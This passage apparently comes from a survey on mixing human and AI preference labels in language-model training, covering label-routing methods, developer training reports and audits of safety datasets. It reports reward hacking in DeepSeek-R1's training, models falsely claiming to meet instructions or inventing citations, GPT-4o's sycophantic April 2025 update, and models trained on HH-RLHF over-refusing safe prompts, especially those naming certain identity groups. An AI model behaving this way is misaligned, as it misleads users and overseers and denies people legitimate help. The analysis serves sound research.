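Another way to use human judgement more narrowly is to have people label only some of the pairs. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed HyPER, which sends each pair either to people or to a language model. They used MultiPref, a dataset of roughly 10,000 pairs with labels from both, to train a model that predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels. HyPER then picks the mix with the best predicted performance.

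Reward models trained on HyPER's mixtures of human and AI labels did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only one kind. When the reward model chose the best of several replies, the gain was 2% to 3%. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger saving. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, GPT-4o first labels every pair. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and sort the pairs by how strongly its scores support GPT-4o's choice. They keep the labels with strong support, reverse those that the scores strongly contradict, and ask people to label a batch of the uncertain pairs in between. They then train the next reward model on the well-supported labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times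 by default. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and using human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with DPO on the resulting HH-RLHF labels, beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons. It won 55.7% when trained on the full set of "human" labels, and 52.5% when the 6% of pairs given human labels were chosen at random.

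Xu and colleagues had changed many of those "human" labels before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They did this to remove annotation errors, and DPO did work better on the resulting labels than on the originals, which gave a win rate of only 51.0% on HH-RLHF. But the original annotators would score only about 75% against the new labels, the same as GPT-4o.

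The experiment therefore shows that targeted labels can recover a standard that a reward model had already made consistent by using every human label in the dataset. It doesn't show that 6% of ordinary human labels would match the full set. In practice, the chosen labels would contain mistakes, and RLTHF would count each mistake four times. The 6% is also a share of labels, not of labeling time, and difficult pairs probably take longer to judge.

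Neither method selects pairs because they are subjective. HyPER sends a pair to people if doing so is expected to improve a benchmark score, and RLTHF does so if the reward model is uncertain about the pair. *AURA* (2026) estimates whether people would agree with a judge model's choice and uses that estimate to select pairs for human review. All three could send people a factual question that is hard for the model and leave a matter of taste to the model.

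For the login request, a model may have low confidence about whether a fix lets in wrong passwords, though a test could settle it. It may also predict with high confidence that most people will like a chatty explanation, though many won't. RLTHF would tend to get the password label from people and the tone label from the model, nearly the reverse of reserving human labels for questions that can't be checked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) records how objective and how controversial each pair is, and a developer could use such tags to route pairs by subjectivity instead.

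*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty that more labels could reduce from real disagreement among people. Suppose 50 people have labelled one item and split evenly, while nobody has labelled another. A judge model may predict an even split for both, but another label would add little to the first item and could change the estimate for the second a good deal. Lail's method combines the judge's prediction with the labels already collected to estimate how much one more label would reveal.

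Lail tested it on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence follows from the other. When a tenth of the pairs were sent for more labels, choosing them by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by ignorance, because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all of them. The judge's stated confidence was no use, since it averaged above 90 out of 100 even though its predictions were often far off. The test didn't involve preferences between replies, though the distinction matters there too.

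### The login function as three questions

For the login request, a developer can replace the overall preference with three questions:

| Question | Who or what answers it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function accept right passwords and reject wrong ones? | Unit tests, including one for a wrong password with an accented letter | The tests miss another case |
| Is the message clear and courteous? | Several annotators, who see the message without the code | People's tastes differ, or length influences their answers |
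| Does the code expose passwords or break another safety rule? | A program that searches for direct logging, then a reviewer who can read code and has the safety policy | The code leaks passwords indirectly, or the policy is unclear |

With separate questions, the developer can also see whether people disagree about taste or fact, which an overall preference would hide. A later section describes ways to keep safety labels and rewards separate during training.

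The questions still miss some errors. A reply can contain a safe, working fix and a courteous explanation that attributes the bug to the wrong line of code. The tests don't cover the explanation, and annotators who can't see the code won't know that it is false.

### Qualities that nobody wrote down

Critics of narrow questions say that a model will neglect whatever the questions leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence of this even with the stronger judge. Model judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria rewarded a reply for including something, which encourages longer replies with more claims. No people made these comparisons, and the link between these changes and the type of criterion is only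 a correlation.

An overall score can catch some of what a rubric misses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* compared the two on RewardBench v2, where the rubric alone reached 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. On factual questions, the rubric reached 69.4 and the overall score 76.8. In training, however, the rubric alone produced better writing than the overall score alone, with 57.9 against 53.2 on WritingBench.

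Other methods improve the criteria themselves. *CriticGen* (2026) generates criteria with the answer as input, so that they can cover a specific omission. People rated these criteria 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage on 240 answers, compared with 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in them before training starts, though these methods can fix only the gaps they detect.

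Feedback collected with RLBFF is more likely to cover qualities the developer forgot to ask about, because annotators write about whatever they notice. Its consensus filter then discards most of the unusual remarks, so a developer who uses it should have someone read a sample of what it removes. Continuing to collect overall preferences on a small share of pairs would also help. When people consistently choose the reply that scores worse on every written criterion, the developer can ask them why and add the missing question.

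## What developers report about their own training

Most of the experiments described so far trained small models in short runs. Developers of larger models publish technical reports on how they combined verifiable and subjective rewards in full-scale training, and they sometimes publish a post-mortem after a bad release. However, they seldom repeat an expensive run with one part changed, so the reports rarely show what each part contributed.

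Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, was an early public recipe for combining preference tuning with verifiable rewards. The institute began with supervised fine-tuning, then used direct preference optimization on pairs of replies that GPT-4o had rated, and finished with reinforcement learning on math problems and instructions for which a program could check the replies.

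Two later Chinese developers, DeepSeek and StepFun, put verifiable rewards first. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's reasoning model, and *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes StepFun's 10-billion-parameter model, which reads both images and text. A third company, Moonshot AI, trained Kimi K2 (2025) on both verifiable and subjective tasks and had the model grade its own replies where no check existed.

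| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 | STEP3-VL-10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for checkable tasks | Answer-matching rules and code tests | Answer checks and code tests, with judge models for some instructions | Geometric measures, and a large model that checks answers |
| Reward for other tasks | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | The model's own rankings against rubrics | A judge model that compares each reply with a stronger model's reply |
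| Some of the human input | Rewriting and checking example replies | Preference data, rubrics and expert-written prompts | Prompts from public model-comparison sites |
| A guard against reward hacking | Only 400 steps with preference-based reward | Retraining the judge on checkable tasks | Penalties for mixed languages, invented citations and overconfidence |

### DeepSeek-R1: a short final phase

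DeepSeek used two rounds of reinforcement learning, with a large round of SFT between them. In the first round, verifiers scored mathematics, code and logic problems, and another reward encouraged the model to reason in a single language. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

The second round lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek introduced general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. In the example it published, the helpfulness reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek could detect this decline because contest problems have right answers, but no verifier would have detected it if the same reward had made the model's essays worse.

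DeepSeek got the preference labels for that reward from its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of replies four times, in a random order each time. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs. It also kept preferred and rejected replies similar in length across the dataset.

These steps reduce some systematic errors but don't eliminate them. Because the order is random each time, one pair in eight will by chance have the same order in all four judgements, so any preference for the first reply won't cancel out in those pairs. Matching lengths across the dataset removes the overall advantage of long replies, but DeepSeek-V3 could still have favoured long replies to some kinds of question and short ones to others. Dropping close pairs removes the labels that are probably least reliable, but it also removes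 any examples of how to decide close cases.

DeepSeek assigned each general request to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and each set had its own reward model. The helpfulness model received only the final answer, while the safety model also received the reasoning. If the login request were in the helpfulness set, the safety model would not check whether the fix logged passwords.

The second round raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6 and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Its MATH-500 score rose slightly, from 95.4 to 97.3. The 400 steps with preference-based reward probably account for most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but DeepSeek doesn't report scores from just before those steps.

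The gain on Arena-Hard may also overstate the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so the model trained on a reward that resembled the test. Votes on Arena, where users compare models without knowing their names, are a more independent check. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 was tied for first in Arena's style-adjusted ranking. This suggests users liked the model, but we can't tell from their votes which stage of training was responsible.

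DeepSeek tested its reward for using a single language separately, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. With it, the language stayed consistent and mathematics scores were about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read, knowingly giving up some measured accuracy for a subjective quality.

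Human judgement had more influence on the example replies. Annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model imitated their rewrites to produce more examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says that for tasks without a reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised fine-tuning data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Limiting reinforcement learning gives the model less opportunity to exploit errors in a reward, but using human annotation copies the annotators' taste into the examples.

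People also contributed indirectly to the code tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public and had a language model write programs to generate new tests. The team then used contestants' submitted solutions to filter them. It discarded tests that correct solutions failed, which guards against false negatives, and selected tests that exposed faults in wrong solutions, which guards against false positives. The second step depends on the wrong solutions available, so the tests may miss a mistake that the model makes but no contestant made.

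### Kimi K2: retraining the judge on tasks with answers

Moonshot set out to train on both kinds of task together. Kimi, the company's product site, gives mathematics and competitive programming as typical verifiable tasks and writing a research report as a typical non-verifiable one. For the second kind, Kimi K2 acts as both writer and critic:

1. During SFT, Moonshot trains the model to judge replies, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
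2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a general request. Acting as the critic, it compares them in pairs against rubrics and ranks them.
3. The model also attempts problems that have a verifier. Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic while training continues.
4. The updated critic ranks the next replies to general requests.

The third step is meant to keep the critic accurate as the writer changes. Suppose the critic rates a confident but broken login fix above a plain one that works. The tests show which fix works, so training can correct the critic. The critic may then give less weight to confident wording when it rates a research report, which has no tests.

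It is uncertain whether what the critic learns from tests carries over to general requests. The critic can learn from tests that a polished solution may be wrong, but not how much warmth a user wants or whether praise is excessive. Errors in the tests would also affect the critic's scores for general requests. A second training run with a frozen critic would show how much updating the critic helps.

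A model that judges its own work may also miss the mistakes it tends to make, as may have happened to the 8-billion-parameter model in the cheap-verifier experiments. Kimi K2 is far larger and was first trained to judge replies, so it may not fail in the same way, but the risk is a reason to keep people involved in checking the critic.

Some of Moonshot's rubrics express general values for the assistant, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and the data team writes others for particular kinds of request. The critic must apply any rubric that Moonshot marks as mandatory but can weigh the rest against its own judgement. People therefore still decide many of the criteria that the model uses for grading.

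Moonshot combines several checks for complex instructions. A program verifies requirements such as length, and a judge model assesses those that need interpretation. A further check looks for replies in which the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction. For example, if a user asks for an explanation of a login bug in under 100 words, this check should catch a 150-word reply in which the model claims to have met the limit.

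Like Dr. GRPO, Moonshot's training algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences between the critic's scores. Moonshot also penalises replies that exceed the length budget for their type of task, which limits the reward a model can gain by padding.

In July, Moonshot published *Kimi K3* (2026), which introduces a larger successor with 2.8 trillion parameters and again emphasises reinforcement learning across several domains, including general tasks.

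### STEP3-VL-10B: penalties alongside the preference score

StepFun divided its reinforcement learning into three stages. The model trained for 600 rounds with verifiable rewards, then 300 with preference-based rewards. In the final 500 rounds, it was trained to combine several attempts into one answer, again with verifiable rewards. The preference stage accounted for 21% of the rounds and about 18% of the replies the model generated.

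Some of the verifiable rewards are simple measurements. If the model being trained has to point to an object in a picture, a program calculates how far its answer is from the right position, and the reward falls with distance. For general visual questions, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compares the answer with a reference. StepFun found this more robust than matching text, because GPT-OSS-120B recognises equivalent expressions and copes better with imperfect reference answers. It can also penalise a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

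This makes the "verifiable" reward depend partly on a model's judgement. To select prompts with dependable checks, StepFun ran GPT-OSS-120B four times on each and kept only those on which all four runs agreed. If each run erred independently 10% of the time, all four would be wrong in only 1 in 10,000 cases. But the model may misread the same answer every time, and filtering for agreement wouldn't catch that.

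For requests without a checkable answer, a judge model compares the reply with one from a more capable model. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score. StepFun calls this stage RLHF, although the scores come directly from a model rather than a person.

StepFun then adds penalties for specific ways in which a model could raise its score without improving its replies:

- The model loses reward for mixing languages or answering in a different language from the question.
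- The reward becomes zero if a checker detects an invented reference or link.
- The model loses reward for claims that are more certain than the evidence allows.

Setting the reward to zero is stricter than subtracting a fixed amount. If a reply with an invented source would otherwise score 0.9, a penalty of 0.2 leaves it at 0.7, still ahead of an honest but duller reply at 0.6. Under StepFun's rule it scores zero, so the honest reply scores higher. The rule depends on the checker catching invented references, and a model could learn to invent ones that the checker accepts.

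The penalty for overconfidence targets the confident tone that misled Hosking and colleagues' annotators. It has to be balanced against excessive hedging, because a model could avoid the penalty by hedging every answer without getting better at judging what it knows.

### K2-Horizon: separate settings for each kind of task

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a fleet of open-source models, reports separate reinforcement learning settings for five expert models, one each for knowledge work, tool use, search, reasoning and following instructions. The tool-use expert makes 128 attempts at each prompt, while the instruction-following expert makes 8.

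A model is more likely to learn from a hard task if it gets more attempts. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, compared with 8% in 8 attempts.

The settings penalize tool calls for three of the experts. For tool use and search, penalties of 0.3 and 0.1 apply only to correct attempts. A correct attempt that earns 1 point would still earn 0.7 after the larger penalty, so it would rank above a failed attempt unless penalties accumulated. For knowledge work, penalties of 0.3 and 0.05 apply to both correct and failed attempts.

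This difference matters when every attempt fails. Training then doesn't favor one failure over another for the tool-use and search experts, but the knowledge-work expert would learn to fail with fewer penalties. With GRPO, even a small penalty could then dominate training, as the length penalty did in Yu's experiments.

Unlike STEP3-VL-10B's penalties on the content of a reply, these penalties apply to how the model carries out a task. They may discourage wasteful tool calls, but they don't correct a reward model that favours flattery or confident wording.

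### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* on 2 May. According to the second, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

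OpenAI trains such updates with several rewards at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

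For example, suppose a user asks whether her repaired login function is ready to release. It no longer crashes, but it accepts wrong passwords that contain accented letters. One reply points out the fault and another congratulates her. The main reward scores the honest reply 1 point higher, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher.

If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the honest reply still scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight from the main reward to signals like user feedback would each look harmless when tested alone but would reverse the ranking together. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

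The tests before release gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation that measured sycophancy.

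The numbers were favourable, but the testers' impressions gave OpenAI a reason to hold back the update. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) late on 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

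The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. If users give flattering replies a thumbs-up, people in a trial will probably also prefer a flattering model. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers weren't just reporting whether they had enjoyed a reply. In its first account, OpenAI came to a related conclusion, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

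These user votes contained a systematic error, because the difference between approval and quality depended on whether the reply agreed with the user. Collecting more votes would not have removed this error. Random misclicks would have weakened the reward without favouring flattery.

Many of the votes may have been sincere. Users can like a reply at the time and still be worse off for following it, so the error was treating their immediate approval as a measure of what would help them. The episode is consistent with laboratory evidence that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

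The case doesn't establish that the thumbs-up reward alone caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. To separate the causes, it would have had to train and compare versions with and without each change.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early and comment on them. These changes mainly improve the choice of which version to release, so they would catch a harmful reward after training. Changing the reward weights or the feedback itself would address the cause.

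### What developers leave out

Developers choose which failures to describe. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after the public had noticed the change, but a developer might never report a subtler bias. DeepSeek published its example of reward hacking without such pressure, and the example is useful evidence that the problem occurs in large models. Readers can't infer from it how often other developers had the same problem without reporting it.

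Information about human preference labels is especially scarce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series includes the largest recent public collections made for training models. Contracts with data vendors often prohibit publication by default, so a developer may not have the right to release the labels.

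Outsiders also don't know how much of the latest models' preference data comes from people and how much comes from AI annotators. Lambert adds that many new teams don't collect human labels and instead use AI feedback or existing reward models. The term "human preferences" in a technical report can therefore mean people's direct choices, a reward model trained on such choices long ago, or a language model's predictions of what people would choose. Each of these has different errors, and outsiders can't run the repeat tests and audits described earlier without the labels.

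Without releasing any replies, a developer could publish its annotators' instructions, the share of labels that came from people, and how often annotators gave the same answer when they saw the same pair of replies twice. For user feedback, it could also report how often users approved of replies that experts had found wrong.

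## Audits of safety labels

Outsiders can't examine the safety labels behind most commercial models, but several public datasets show how people judge harm. One of the first was HH-RLHF (Helpful and Harmless), which Anthropic released in 2022. Its replies come from early models that made mistakes newer ones rarely make, but researchers still use it. In 2026, for instance, Wu used all of its training pairs in corruption experiments.

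### The Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic collected the dataset in two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies from the model and marked the more harmful of two. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get varied examples.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined how crowdworkers interpreted this task. Many wrote prompts about violence, theft, drugs or racist language. Others asked whether time only flows forward, or what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each prompt is, so these questions count as much in training as requests for help with violent crimes.

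The researchers then read the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. They developed categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random sample of 4,200, a tenth of the harmless part.

| Category | What the preferred reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
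| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

With a sample this large, chance would move these shares by only one or two percentage points. The judgements behind them are less certain, because the authors read the conversations themselves, with only one author reading each.

The crowdworkers hadn't necessarily made mistakes, because they had to choose between two replies that were often both bad. Suppose one login fix writes passwords to a public web page and another writes them to a private file. An annotator who marks the second as less harmful is right, but neither fix is safe. A reward model can still learn something from such pairs, since it needs only the order of the replies. But it is dangerous for a developer to treat the preferred reply as a good example and train a model to copy it.

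Chehbouni and colleagues began their own training with that copying step, which is common before DPO. They trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, older models with little or no previous safety training, on three versions of the data. One had only the helpful part, one had everything, and one left out every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that a model may wrongly refuse because of a word or topic. Each cell gives the shares of safe and unsafe prompts refused, in that order.

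| Training data | GPT-2 Large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Full dataset | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Without identity terms | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The harmless part taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, but also to refuse many safe ones. Some of these apparent refusals were probably expressions of confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a reply that apologised for not understanding the question could count as one. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset and in 0.1% of those from GPT-2 trained on the helpful part. This is consistent with the model having learned from the many preferred replies that failed to answer.

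Refusals also depended on whom the prompt mentioned. In a second test, the researchers substituted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". "Young" appears more often in the helpful part of the dataset, while terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, so the models may have learned to associate some groups with harm.

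Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. But across XSTest as a whole, it didn't make the models better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. GPT-2 refused about 12 percentage points fewer unsafe prompts and 11 points fewer safe ones. The filter also shrank the dataset, so a fairer comparison would be with a dataset that had the same number of conversations removed at random.

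Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the data to test general methods for learning from preferences. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often describing it as unavoidable. The audit suggests that the labels cause part of this trade-off. If training rewards confused replies over harmful ones, a model can become less helpful even when the two goals don't conflict.

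### Inferring an annotator's rules from her labels

The crowdworkers had no safety policy to follow, but annotators who have one still disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement:

- Annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly.
- The policy is ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language", for example, leaves open whether a history lesson may quote it.
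- Annotators understand the policy in the same way but hold different values about what counts as harm.

These match the error, ambiguity and difference of opinion in the login example at the start. Developers could ask annotators to explain each label, but that takes time, and the explanations may not describe how the annotators decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead use Annotator Policy Models to infer each annotator's implicit rules from her labels.

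The researchers first built a vocabulary for describing texts by using GPT-4o to list safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. After merging similar entries, they had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". They then used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, to determine which concepts were present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts describe only what a text contains, and the annotator decides whether it is harmful.

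The researchers then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the weights of the concepts present in a text add up to at least a set threshold. The other learns a short list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions", and predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. Both versions predict "safe" unless the text contains evidence that it is unsafe.

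Oesterling and colleagues tested whether this method recovers an annotator's real rules by creating two artificial annotators with GPT-4o, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe. The rules inferred for the first annotator relied on drugs and those for the second relied on weapons, which matched the instructions.

They also trained the models on labels from five ordinary AI annotators. On BeaverTails, accuracy was 80% to 83% for three of the annotators and 71% to 76% for the other two. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, it was 74% to 80% for all five. The accuracy of over 80% given in their summary therefore describes only the better results. Accuracy can also look high when most texts are safe. Of the texts that the AI annotators had called unsafe, the rule lists found only 47% to 78% in BeaverTails and 48% to 62% in WildGuardMix. The rule lists therefore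 only partly describe how an annotator decides.

In a further test, a language model edited passages to remove whatever had led the inferred rules to predict "unsafe", and the AI annotators then judged the new versions. In most cases the annotators agreed with the rules' prediction for the edited text, which suggests that many of the inferred rules affect their decisions. Some edits only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

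### What the rules revealed in DICES

The researchers then studied human annotators in DICES, a dataset in which people judged a chatbot's responses to users who were trying to provoke it. The version they used has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people, for 43,050 ratings in total, plus reference labels from safety experts. This analysis needed a new list of concepts that recorded who did what, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject".

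Oesterling and colleagues inferred one set of rules from each annotator's labels and another from the experts' labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the annotator's set. They found three patterns in which annotators called a reply unsafe and the experts called it safe.

Some annotators labelled a reply unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. The task was to judge only the reply, so the researchers class this as a failure to follow the instructions. A reward model trained on such labels could penalise a good refusal because the request was harmful.

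Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. A third pattern involved friendly follow-up questions, which could encourage the user to continue a harmful topic. The researchers blame both patterns on the policy, which didn't say whether such replies were acceptable.

Annotators' safety labels also differed by demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Most millennials called the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators tended to see this as unsafe medical advice, while those with less education tended to see it as safe. Each example is a single conversation, and the researchers don't claim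 that age or education caused the differences.

For most groups, some rules identified replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A majority vote would discard those judgements. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the policy covers harms that any group sees.

Under that proposal, the model refuses more as the developer adds more groups, because the rules can only label a reply unsafe. If one group considers a frank answer about sexual health harmful and another considers refusing to answer harmful, the combined rules will reflect only the first group's objection. The models trained on HH-RLHF show that excessive refusal can itself harm particular groups.

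As the researchers acknowledge, the method shows what annotators disagree about but not why. The researchers had to read the inferred rules and decide whether an annotator had misunderstood the task, filled a gap in the policy or applied her own values. Someone who calls a conversation unsafe because of the user's words may have misread the instructions, or may think that a polite answer to such a user is wrong. Different rules can also fit the same labels.

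### Borderline requests in PluriHarms

Many safety datasets consist mainly of requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so people appear to agree more than they would on ordinary hard cases. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset with more cases in between. A language model rewrote each of 5,692 existing prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to plainly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 of the results to cover a mix of topics and over-represent borderline cases. One hundred people rated every prompt from 0 to 100.

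The intended level of harm correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, so the rewriting worked reasonably well. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Ratings were higher when a prompt involved immediate physical danger or harm to children, and lower when the harm was psychological or social.

Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. People who had seen more toxic content online gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These effects are too small to predict how a particular person will rate a prompt, so a demographically balanced panel will still miss most of the differences between individuals.

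Li and colleagues had no repeat ratings of the same prompts, so some of the remaining variation may come from people who would answer differently a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this instability in the PluriHarms ratings, using three pairs of prompts they judged to be paraphrases. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone rated one wording of a dangerous technical request 100 and the other 0.

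Their main result uses a different measure, which covers all the topics. For each person and topic, they divided the variation in the ratings by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They call people with a high ratio inconsistent. When the researchers split the annotators in half by this ratio, the inconsistent half rated prompts as less harmful by about 13 points on average. Across individuals, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

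Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. In their appendix, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If these counts cover all 150 prompts, keeping only the more consistent annotators changes about 11% of verdicts, which is lower than the reported figure. The 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, which would be 28 of 150 prompts.

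It is also doubtful that a high ratio means inconsistency, because Li and colleagues designed the prompts on each topic to differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one person rates three prompts about drugs 10, 50 and 90 according to how dangerous each request is, and another rates them 85, 90 and 95 because she objects to the topic. The first person may come out as less consistent because her ratings vary more, even though she judged each request more carefully. This could also explain why "consistent" annotators are stricter.

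The result shows that the choice of annotators can change safety verdicts when panels are small. The lenient annotators may not have been careless, so a developer who removed them could unintentionally make the policy stricter.

### Psychiatrists who used the same rubric

Developers sometimes respond to disagreement by hiring experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three psychiatrists would agree about 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised rating together for 90 minutes, then scored each reply on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

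The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. By convention, a value below 0.40 indicates poor agreement.

| Scale | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
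| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The boundaries scale measures how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limitations. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, while another gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

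The boundaries scale scored −0.203 on a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one. But a fixed difference in strictness can also produce a negative value. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, alpha is about −1, even though the raters never disagree about which reply is better.

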